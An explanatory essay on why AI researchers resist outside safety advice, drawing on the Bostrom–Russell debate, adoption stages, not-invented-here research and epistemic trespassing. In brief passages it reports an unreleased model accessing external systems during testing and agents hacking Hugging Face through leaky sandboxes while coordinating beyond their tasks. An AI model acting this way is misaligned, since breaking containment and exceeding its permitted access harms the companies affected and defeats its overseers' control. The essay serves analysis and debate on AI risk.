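# Why AI experts resist safety advice from outside their field, and what a respected sponsor changes

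## Outside advice, sponsors and what counts as adoption

For more than two decades, people who do not build artificial intelligence have advised those who do on how to keep it safe. AI researchers took up some of this advice, usually late, and ignored much of it. People still disagree about whether researchers ignored it because of its content or because of who gave it, and the best-known case does not settle the question.

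In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could come to far exceed human intelligence, that such a system might well wipe people out, and that work on preventing this should start long before anyone knew how to build one. This danger is now called existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The book was a hit, but much of the field disliked it. David Krueger, then a student of deep learning in Montreal and now a professor there, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) that AI researchers often dismissed it as "philosophy". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) considered it closer to science fiction, and told a lecture audience that the first thing to ask about a frightening article on AI is whether its author knows anything about the technology. Oren Etzioni, a well-known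 AI researcher, wrote in 2016 that few experts saw a threat, and quoted an unnamed fellow of the field's professional association who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Stuart Russell had been voicing the same worry as Bostrom since 2013, and no one could reasonably doubt that he knew the technology. He is a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote, with Peter Norvig, the textbook that educated generations of AI researchers, as Physics Today noted in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by challenging his evidence. Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Etzioni had asked only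 when superintelligence would arrive, and had treated "more than 25 years" as a sign that the respondent saw no threat, though Russell himself had given that answer. Etzioni published a cordial response in which he apologised for the Trump line but held to his view on much of the rest.

Bostrom, a philosopher, and Russell, a textbook author, made different arguments, so comparing how readers responded to them doesn't isolate the effect of who was speaking. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of Russell's *Human Compatible* ranked it above Bostrom's book as proof that top scientists take the problem seriously, because it was newer and by "a more domain-relevant expert". But the review also described two very different books. Bostrom explored one outrageous scenario after another, while Russell began with Facebook and self-driving cars, discussed the far future only when he had to, and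 argued for a weaker claim. A reader who was unmoved by Bostrom but agreed with Russell might have been responding to Russell's name, or to a milder argument made five years later.

Advice like Bostrom's is an outside recommendation, meaning safety advice from people whose training and reputation lie outside the field that would have to follow it. Russell acted as a sponsor, someone with high standing inside a field who publicly vouches for a recommendation and presses colleagues to adopt it. Krueger recounts that Bill Gates supplied a quote for the back cover of *Superintelligence* and that Stephen Hawking put his name to a warning about AI in April 2014. Both were far better known than Russell, but they were not sponsors in this sense because they had not made their names in AI research. An eminent AI researcher who agrees with a recommendation but doesn't say so publicly is not a sponsor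 either.

### Four stages of adoption

Whether AI researchers adopted Bostrom's advice depends on what counts as adoption. Adoption has four stages: people in a field notice a recommendation, agree with it, practise it, and are required to follow it. The stages often come in that order, but a recommendation can stop at any of them.

Noticing outside advice takes little effort. By Krueger's account, *Superintelligence* annoyed virtually all AI researchers, who would happily have kept dismissing the subject if they had not felt the need to defend themselves in public. An email thread about it in his own research group ran to 66 replies, but nobody had to change any code. The attention still mattered, because people cannot agree with advice they have not heard, and when Krueger arrived in 2013 he found that most of his colleagues had never really thought about the question.

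The most visible agreement came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a "global priority" to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, just as it should for pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. The statement included no specific measures and committed the signers to nothing in particular. Krueger, who initiated it, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world was still not taking the necessary steps.

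Practice means following the advice as part of the job. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the idea comes from other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called it an "aspirational north star", which suggests that the company has started but still has some way to go. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each phase of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to close monitoring once OpenAI's own staff use the model.

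A recommendation becomes required when a law or other binding rule obliges people to follow it, whether or not they agree with it. Companies can follow or support a recommendation before that happens. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its safety practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also announced its support for SB 813, a California bill on independent safety assessments that had not yet become law.

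Medicine has a better-tested version of these stages. Pathman and colleagues proposed in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (1996) that doctors who follow a guideline first become aware of it, then agree with it, decide to adopt it, and finally adhere to it regularly. They mailed questionnaires about two vaccine recommendations to 3,014 family physicians and paediatricians in nine American states, and about two thirds replied.

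| Step | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | Acellular pertussis vaccine for the fourth and fifth doses |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| Agree | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Adopt | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Adhere | 30.1% | 35.2% |

Nearly every doctor knew of the hepatitis B advice, but fewer than a third followed it regularly. The biggest drop came after doctors had decided to adopt it. With the pertussis vaccine, the drop was spread more evenly across the steps between knowing the advice and following it. Doctors reported their own behavior, so true adherence may have been even lower.

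More doctors adopted the hepatitis B advice than agreed with it. About 11% of all the physicians adopted it without agreeing, the only significant exception to Pathman and colleagues' model, which otherwise held up well. Pathman and colleagues also distinguished deciding to follow advice from actually following it, which matters when a company announces that it has adopted something.

AI researchers can also go through the stages out of order. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and more than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea, central to Bostrom's case, that an AI pursuing almost any goal would find it useful to keep itself running and gather resources. Some 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from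 AI are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Only one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole field. They do suggest that researchers can endorse the concern without knowing much of the argument for it, and such researchers may withdraw their support when asked to do something that takes a lot of time or money.

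### Who counts as an outsider

In 2014 the line between the AI field and outsiders was fairly easy to draw. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) divides the history of AI safety into three periods. Until about 2000 the subject was mostly speculation. More formal work followed, much of it by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute for the purpose. After *Superintelligence*, money and talent arrived, and researchers ran a growing number of experiments. Today the companies that build the most capable systems do safety research themselves, and they employ people to do much of what Bostrom urged from outside.

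The outsiders of 2026 are therefore often different people: safety engineers from older industries, social scientists, independent evaluators, governments. One example is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety but cannot make anyone act on the grades. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, credited OpenAI with a wide range of outside testing, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

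Other efforts are hard to classify as either outside or inside advice. Academics, AI developers, officials and members of civil society contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and Bengio and Russell were on its steering committee.

A researcher's standing can also vary from one part of AI to another. Krueger remembers researchers around him dismissing Russell as "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", a label for the methods that came before machine learning took over. The people then building deep learning saw Russell as something of an outsider, even though he wrote the main AI textbook.

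People argue over the boundary because it has important consequences. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that a discipline's borders affect what researchers read, whom they work with and how they judge one another's work. In AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a critic objects that when the heads of technology companies write open letters about AI, they are in effect deciding whose expertise counts. Someone who fears extinction may see a signatory of such a letter as a sponsor, while someone who works on AI's current harms may see the same person as a gatekeeper. So in each case it helps to ask who would have to change their work, and in which field the adviser was respected at the time.

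### Extrinsic and intrinsic measures

Knowing how close a recommendation is to being adopted does not explain why it progressed. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Seth Baum (2017) divides the ways of influencing researchers into two kinds. Extrinsic measures constrain or pay researchers. For example, a regulator may forbid a design, or an institution may reward one. The premise is that researchers would not choose the safer design on their own, so someone has to monitor compliance and punish violations. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to act. These can include social norms within a research community, a stigma on harmful work, a more appealing way of presenting the case, or a messenger whom researchers respect.

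Baum also argues that extrinsic measures have an intrinsic side, because researchers' reactions to a measure can determine whether it works. Laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, though the authorities rarely enforce them, because people support them. Baum also notes that people sometimes believe a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, as a protest against the government's repression of speech. The amendment has never passed, so the example shows how a measure could backfire but is no evidence that one would. Baum had little earlier research on such measures in AI to draw on, and most of his examples come from other fields.

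Still, the mechanism is easy to imagine in AI. Suppose a law required a safety case before every large training run. Engineers who thought the exercise worthwhile would look for ways their system could fail. At another company, engineers who thought it pointless could skip that search and still produce a document of the same length with the same headings. Both companies would be under the requirement, but only the first would have something like a practice of looking for failures, and a regulator might struggle to tell them apart.

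### Four views of why advice succeeds or fails

Four views compete to explain what a field does with outside advice.

- Experts resist it out of interest and habit, more or less regardless of its merits.
- Experts are right to be wary, because outsiders often lack the evidence or skills to judge, and sound advice can win on its merits.
- A sponsor is decisive, and advice gets nowhere until a respected insider vouches for it.
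- Rules and accidents are decisive, and a field changes when someone compels it to or when something goes wrong.

The same person can be both resistant and justifiably wary. A researcher may have a good reason to doubt Bostrom and also a career that makes the doubt comfortable. A sponsor can help in either case. If experts resist out of habit, a sponsor marks the advice as coming from one of their own. Experts who are wary for good reason can treat the sponsor's backing as a quality check, since somebody competent has examined the advice and staked a reputation on it. An outside observer would see the same result either way, with experts taking up advice they had ignored once the right person backs it.

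The sharper conflict is between explaining adoption by sponsors and explaining it by rules and accidents, though even this depends on the stage of adoption. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The incident evidently set the timing. It is unclear whether it also persuaded anyone who had not already accepted the case for tighter controls, and an insider might have made that case successfully years earlier. Both explanations could hold if sponsors get a field to agree with advice it has noticed, and rules and accidents then get the field to act on it. The explanations exclude each other only in their strict versions, which hold that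 adoption always needs a sponsor, or that it always needs a rule or an accident. A single recommendation that a field adopted without a sponsor would disprove the first, and one that a field adopted without a rule or an accident would disprove the second.

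## The view that experts resist from habit, status and interest

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber complained in *Science* that scholars had studied closely how religion and ideology obstruct discoveries, but had paid little attention to how scientists do. His paper, *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*, gave several reasons why scientists reject good ideas, including that the idea came from someone outside their specialty. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004), in a letter headed *resistance to scientific discovery*, counted 173 citations to Barber's paper.

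On this view, AI researchers find it unpleasant to believe that their work might be dangerous, and acting on that belief would require sacrifices, while dismissing it has no drawbacks, at least for a while. So they hold a warning to a stricter standard of proof than they would apply to a promising new technique, and decide that it falls short. They go back to work feeling honest, without having found out whether the warning is right.

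### "Not invented here"

Engineers have long used the phrase "not invented here" for teams that ignore ideas from elsewhere. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, looked for this pattern in 50 project teams at the research laboratory of a large American corporation. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the laboratory's professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work. Managers rated the projects they knew on a seven-point scale. Katz and Allen then sorted the teams into five groups of ten by the average time their members had been on the project.

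| Average time on the team | Under 1.5 years | 1.5–2.4 years | 2.5–3.4 years | 3.5–4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance rating | 4.29 | 4.89 | 4.87 | 4.82 | 4.07 |

Teams' performance rose with average tenure, levelled off, and then fell. Katz and Allen fitted the curve performance = 4.89 × T^0.27 × e^(−0.10T), where T is average tenure in years. The T^0.27 factor rises quickly and then slowly, as people learn to work together. The exponential factor shrinks by just under a tenth every year. Their product peaks at 0.27/0.10, or 2.7 years. The curve accounts for more than 80% of the variation, but Katz and Allen fitted it to moving averages, which had already smoothed away much of the scatter.

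Among the 30 teams with an average tenure of at least two and a half years, longer tenure went with somewhat lower performance even when Katz and Allen held age constant (a correlation of −0.28). Age had almost no connection with performance when they held tenure constant (−0.08), so having older engineers doesn't seem to explain the lower performance of long-standing teams. These teams also talked less with professionals outside the company, as the folklore predicts.

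Katz and Allen found that old teams were more isolated and did worse, which fits "not invented here" but also fits plain boredom. Members of these teams also talked less among themselves, although Katz and Allen had expected a team that shuts out the world to be close-knit. Nobody recorded whether anyone had offered these teams a good outside idea, or what they did with it.

In *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (2019), Hannen, Antons and colleagues measured the syndrome, which they define as a negative attitude to knowledge from another field, organisation or place. They begin with a German engineering association that took six of its members' unsolved technical problems to outside problem-solvers and received nearly 20 proposals for each. According to Hannen and colleagues, many of the proposals were feasible, but the members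 adopted none because their developers insisted on working out their own solutions.

People may also reject an outside idea because it costs too much to adapt, raises questions about who owns it, or doesn't work with existing equipment. Hannen and colleagues list these reasons but doubt that they explain such a systematic refusal. They are probably right, though a feasible outside solution can still be worse value than one developed in-house. In their survey of 565 research and development projects, a negative attitude toward outside knowledge was associated with less use of it, which was in turn associated with less project success. People who had this attitude but habitually took others' perspective used about as much outside knowledge as people without it. So it may be easier to limit the attitude's effects than to change the attitude, although people who take others' perspective may differ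 in other ways.

The German association's outsiders offered to solve problems that the engineers already had, whereas outside safety advice such as Bostrom's gave AI researchers a new problem. People who turn down free help are presumably no more open to extra work. But avoiding extra work is an ordinary reason to say no, so the refusal needs less psychological explanation.

### What researchers have to lose

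According to Antons and Piller (2015), in *Opening the black box of "not invented here"*, the attitude can protect a person's self-image or group, express their values, keep their beliefs consistent, or get them something they want. The motives people attribute to AI researchers are about as varied, and they do not all have the same effect.

Outside advice can threaten a researcher's sense of who they are. Hannen and colleagues describe a study by Lifshitz-Assaf (2018) of NASA's attempts to bring in solutions from outside. Some researchers tried to preserve their professional identity and did not take up the solutions, while others changed how they saw their job and adapted well. People go into research in large part to solve problems themselves, so a stranger's solution could feel like a demotion.

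A safety warning can threaten identity more seriously, because it suggests that a person's achievements were harmful. Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He writes that for a long time he minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe. He couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", which means believing what one's interests, identity or comfort require.

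Years of investment in a field can also make a new idea hard to accept. The mathematician Steve Smale suggests in *obstructions to new ideas* that this can happen without self-interest. A scientist's view of the field matures early, perhaps by the age of 30, and later ideas fall outside it almost by definition. Smale compares this to the way people settle into their first language.

David Krueger describes a similar pattern across a whole field in *Facing ai extinction* (2023). He writes that after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most AI researchers had by 2012 stopped asking "what if we succeed at replicating human intelligence?" and narrowed their aims to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, he says, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and often did not know the arguments themselves. In Field's survey, most experts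 had at best heard of instrumental convergence, which supports that last point.

If experts resist partly because of what they have invested in their field, senior people should be the hardest to persuade. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2022) offers some evidence of this. While he was a student in Tübingen, Hobbhahn had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety with academics, ranging from brief chats to group meetings and invited talks. Most people were more open than he had expected, but more senior academics tended to dismiss the subject faster.

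Hobbhahn offers three possible explanations. Senior academics' status depends on their current research. They had far more power and experience than the student lecturing them. And they had watched AI disappoint people for years, so they were sceptical of claims that it would soon be highly capable. Only the first is a matter of self-interest, and the third is a decent reason for doubting such claims. Hobbhahn also warns that he spoke with only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued. Katz and Allen's data are another reason not to give seniority too much weight. Individual engineers showed no clear change in their contacts the longer they had been in the job, and the decline appeared only when Katz and Allen grouped the engineers by team.

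Most of the people Hobbhahn talked to were doctoral students, who had less to protect but needed to publish. They knew that safety was not an established academic field and working on it might leave them without publications or make other academics take them less seriously. Many asked how they could contribute, but they often preferred to redescribe their existing topic as safety research, as Hobbhahn admits he had done himself. Even those who agreed that safety was a really big problem rarely changed their work. Publication incentives can therefore stop people from acting on advice they accept. Status also affected what they would read. Hobbhahn found that they tended to ignore blog posts but take papers seriously, even papers that had not been peer reviewed.

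Researchers may also fear losing money or freedom. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) used the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe science to the public and to politicians, sometimes to win resources or protect their autonomy. One of his examples is a 1982 report by America's National Academy of Sciences on scientific communication and national security. AI researchers probably do boundary-work too, but there is little direct evidence that fear of regulation made them doubt the risk.

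In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as saying that to argue against AI is to argue against safer cars and better diagnoses. The remark isn't clear evidence of self-interest, since someone who feared regulation might say it, but someone worried about car crashes might say it too. Russell replies that accidents can cost an industry far more than caution does. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. A nuclear engineer who cared only about the industry's money should have wanted more safety advice in 1985. Self-interest gives people a reason to oppose safety measures only if they don't expect an accident, or expect to have left the industry by then.

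Russell puts more weight on loyalty to the group. A major report from AI100, a long-running study of AI's future, had said without argument that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell thought this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly said so. He suspected "tribalism", an instinct to unite against what looked like attacks on AI. He found the claim an odd defense of AI, since it amounted to a promise that the field would fail.

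Russell had also collected the worst arguments he had read in articles or heard at conferences. One was that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. According to Slate Star Codex, his book puts such arguments in a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and notes that all of them came from well-known AI researchers. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because when clever people make arguments that they would mark down in a student's essay, it's reasonable to suspect that something other than the evidence is influencing them. But Russell chose the weakest of many arguments, and anyone could put together a similar list from the people who warn about AI.

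Finally, a researcher can take the danger seriously but assume that someone else is dealing with it. Bengio told himself that if the risks were real, they were remote, and others would find fixes in time. According to Russell, the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the safety culture of advanced societies will deal with any serious AI risk. Russell answers that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, so it cannot be a reason for them to stop. Before the deep-learning boom, Krueger knew the arguments for extinction risk but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. He concluded only after ten years in the field that they mostly didn't. If enough newcomers make that assumption, a field can be confident about a question that hardly anyone in it has examined.

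### Motives on both sides

None of this shows that the researchers were wrong, because people often have a motive to believe things that are true. But a motive does affect how much an observer can learn from someone's opinion. If a professor whose career depends on deep learning would have dismissed the risk whether or not it was real, the dismissal is not evidence either way about how large the risk is.

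Russell's essay answers the sceptics' arguments one by one, and brings up tribalism to explain a claim that came with no argument. He is less fair about motives in general. Etzioni had attributed warnings about AI to fear of the unknown, which Russell calls a "classic ad hominem argument". He is right, but attributing the sceptics' views to tribalism is also an ad hominem argument.

Some people with no obvious motive also doubt the case for existential risk, including Ben Garfinkel, who worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom ran. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he pointed out that engineers already train systems to do subtle things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters. A system might also learn what people want. Garfinkel still thought safety work more valuable than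 most things a person could do. If someone who values safety work this highly can find the argument weak, a professor who raises the same objection deserves a reply, whatever the professor's motives.

Bengio's confession is harder to dismiss, since it does him no credit. But he was writing in October 2026 about a state of mind that ended when ChatGPT came out, almost four years earlier. Someone who now thinks the warnings were right all along has to account for his old opinion, and self-deception is a natural explanation. The letter also contains another explanation. Bengio learned from ChatGPT that AI was much more advanced than he and many others had assumed, and that alone might have changed the mind of a researcher with nothing at stake. Accounts like his also leave out researchers who considered the arguments in 2015, found them unconvincing and still do, because they have no conversion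 to write about.

The people whose warnings Bengio says he ignored were colleagues with the right credentials. If motivated reasoning was the cause, it led him to dismiss warnings from AI researchers as well as philosophers. That fits resistance to the message better than resistance to outsiders.

People who warn about AI's dangers have interests too. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI. In his letter, he reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026, and that LawZero plans to secure billions more. He also urges employees to leave the leading AI companies, and says that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. Russell's essay appeared in the same month as the book it came from, and he directs a research centre devoted to the approach he recommends. An observer who gives less weight to a professor's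 dismissal because of the professor's career should also give somewhat less weight to these warnings. The adjustment should probably be small for Bengio, because he was already one of the most eminent people in his field and had to say publicly that his life's work had helped create the danger in order to take up the cause.

The two sides may also have been closer than talk of denial suggests. Slate Star Codex notes that Russell ends his chapter on the debate with a quotation in which both sceptics and believers want a couple of bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic, differing only in which point they emphasise. If that description was fair in 2019, winning the argument would have changed little about what anyone did.

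Events since 2022 count against the simplest version of the view, that interest decides what people believe. The money to be made from AI has grown enormously. On that view, this should have made the heads of AI companies more dismissive of the danger, but several of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Bengio reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his own at the UN Security Council, about a week before his letter. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point from the pessimists' side. Scientists have often fooled themselves about danger, as Thomas Midgley Jr. did when he gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. But many heads of AI companies openly acknowledge the danger and talk about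 having reconciled themselves to it.

Self-interest may matter most after people have accepted the warning. Krueger suggested in 2023 that many people would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. They could do this without deceiving themselves about the risk. Bengio says that shareholders, profits and the race between companies and countries are real constraints on the heads of AI companies, but he doesn't accept them as excuses.

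He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic shortly before the letter appeared and described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" there. Coxon said people had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. Some saw a decent chance that it would all spiral out of control. They already agreed with the warning, so hearing it again from someone more distinguished might not have changed what they did.

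## The view that experts are right to be wary of outside advice

A researcher with nothing to lose from a safety warning could still have good reason to ignore it. Well-known AI researchers hear far more opinions about AI than they can check, and checking a single argument properly may take days. Roman Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, criticises people who dismiss the danger in *AI Risk Skepticism*, but even he complains that anyone who has seen *Terminator* seems to feel qualified to join in. Researchers have to ignore most of these opinions, and ignoring people from other fields is a quick way to do it. They will sometimes miss good advice, and how much that matters depends on what the advice was about.

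AI also has a long history of failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. These failures help explain the scepticism that Hobbhahn met among senior academics. In 2009 the AAAI, the field's professional association, had a panel of experts examine fears about losing control of AI. Yampolskiy recounts that the panel was sceptical of both large-scale loss of control and an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. But Simon and Hinton were insiders, so their failed predictions also give reason to doubt the field's own forecasts. Researchers have also underestimated progress, as Bengio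 did before ChatGPT.

Much of the early advice was also hard to act on. An engineer can act on advice to run a test, add a restriction or remove a feature. In 2014 Bostrom discussed ways to control a machine that nobody knew how to build, such as isolating it from the outside world, but he gave engineers no test to run on the systems they had. A common objection was that nobody could do useful safety work without a superintelligence to experiment on. Yampolskiy answers that he and others had already published plenty of it, although publication doesn't show that the work would help.

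### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) gives a more principled reason for wariness in *Epistemic Trespassing*. Epistemic trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgement in another, where they lack the relevant evidence or the skills to interpret it. One was Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel prize for his chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no such benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

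Few cases are this clear, because many questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it reliably takes evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have relevant evidence on what killed the dinosaurs. An expert from one of these fields who realises this should be less confident in any answer, unless they have reason to think that trespassing is harmless in this case. Ballantyne considers three possible reasons and thinks they rarely hold.

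- *The other field has nothing relevant to offer.* This is a fair reason to ignore astrologers. But it is hard to tell that a field is worthless without first learning a good deal about it.
- *The trespasser's own evidence settles the question.* If so, it is odd that people are still arguing about it.
- *The trespasser's skills carry over.* They sometimes do, but psychologists have found that skills travel badly.

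Ballantyne spends the most time on whether skills carry over to a new field. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target. After the experimenters changed its depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who hadn't. That was an easy transfer, since little had changed except the depth. In Brazil, children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not do similar sums on paper in a classroom. So trespassers who say their skills carry over should have a track record in the new field. Ballantyne would want to hear a classical pianist play jazz before accepting that the pianist could do so without having studied it.

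By this standard, AI researchers were entitled to doubt a philosopher's opinion about what machines would be able to do, but they had less excuse for ignoring the argument. Ballantyne does not object to experts investigating questions outside their field, or making conditional claims of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows". Much of Bostrom's case was conditional in this way. He argued that if someone builds a machine far more intelligent than people, and its goals differ from theirs, it will probably be dangerous. Working out what follows from an assumption is a philosopher's job. But as Garfinkel pointed out, whether such a machine would have the wrong goals depends partly on how engineers train it, so part of Bostrom's case fell outside his field.

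Noahpinion's blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The title hints at an opposite offence, in which a group claims a question and turns others away without being especially good at answering it. That worry is fair, but the post wrongly presents Ballantyne as telling people to stay in their own fields. He suspects that people must trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, and recommends doing so with a colleague from the other field who can test the answer. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a good trespasser must also have a refined sense of whom to defer to, and how.

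### What prominent sceptics say

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was also not worried by that year's incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", but that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed.

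In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software, and that progress comes gradually in many areas, so no AI will suddenly appear with the power to rule over people. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

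Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and has taught AI to millions of people online, is more suspicious of motives. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he regards the warnings as a wave of publicity meant to shape regulation, and that he said so to a US Senate forum in 2023. In a milder letter in The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), he accepts that the field has "real problems to solve", but says that people have long used fear to get attention and to influence investors and politicians.

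The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even after those methods work. That would give people time to keep control by familiar means such as auditing, monitoring and good security. They want governments to make society more resilient to AI's failures and misuse, and think that drastic measures to prevent a superintelligence could make matters worse.

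All of these sceptics would accept some safety advice. LeCun wants better sandboxes, and Narayanan and Kapoor want audits. But they all reject the claim that AI might kill everyone, and any advice that depends on it.

LeCun's account of the Hugging Face incident is only partly convincing. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit software vulnerabilities, so breaking into things was close to their assignment. But The Batch reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the others, which is hard to describe as doing exactly what they had been asked. The incident also weakens an older argument of LeCun's, quoted by Yampolskiy, that engineers would have to be extremely talented and yet "extremely stupid and careless" about obvious safeguards to build a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch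 a coffee. The argument is weaker because LeCun himself, in 2026, was describing talented engineers who had been careless about safeguards.

### How a layperson can judge between experts

An official who hears LeCun and Bengio disagree probably can't check either one's reasoning. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, the judgment of people qualified to assess expertise (including through degrees and prizes), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

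Laypeople often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman suggests that they can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. This is a weak sign of greater knowledge, because a skilled debater can give the same impression.

Counting the experts on each side is less useful than it seems. Suppose an expert, X, is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. A layperson who gave the claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should multiply the odds by three on learning that X believes it. That makes them 3 to 9, a 25% chance. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the layperson should multiply the odds again, by this ratio:

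P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y copies everything X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 25%, even with a hundred more copiers. If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, the ratio is 3 and the chance rises to 50%. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, which does not require complete independence. The hundreds of signatures on the 2023 extinction statement therefore count as somewhere between one opinion and several hundred, depending on how many signers worked through the arguments themselves.

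Interests are easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun has a similar interest. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he calls large language models a dead end and that his company is building an alternative, so he would benefit if people thought his competitors' systems were neither very capable nor on the way to becoming so. But Bengio has an interest too, since he raises money for safe AI, and the two men shared the same prize, so their interests and credentials do little to help a layperson decide which of them to trust.

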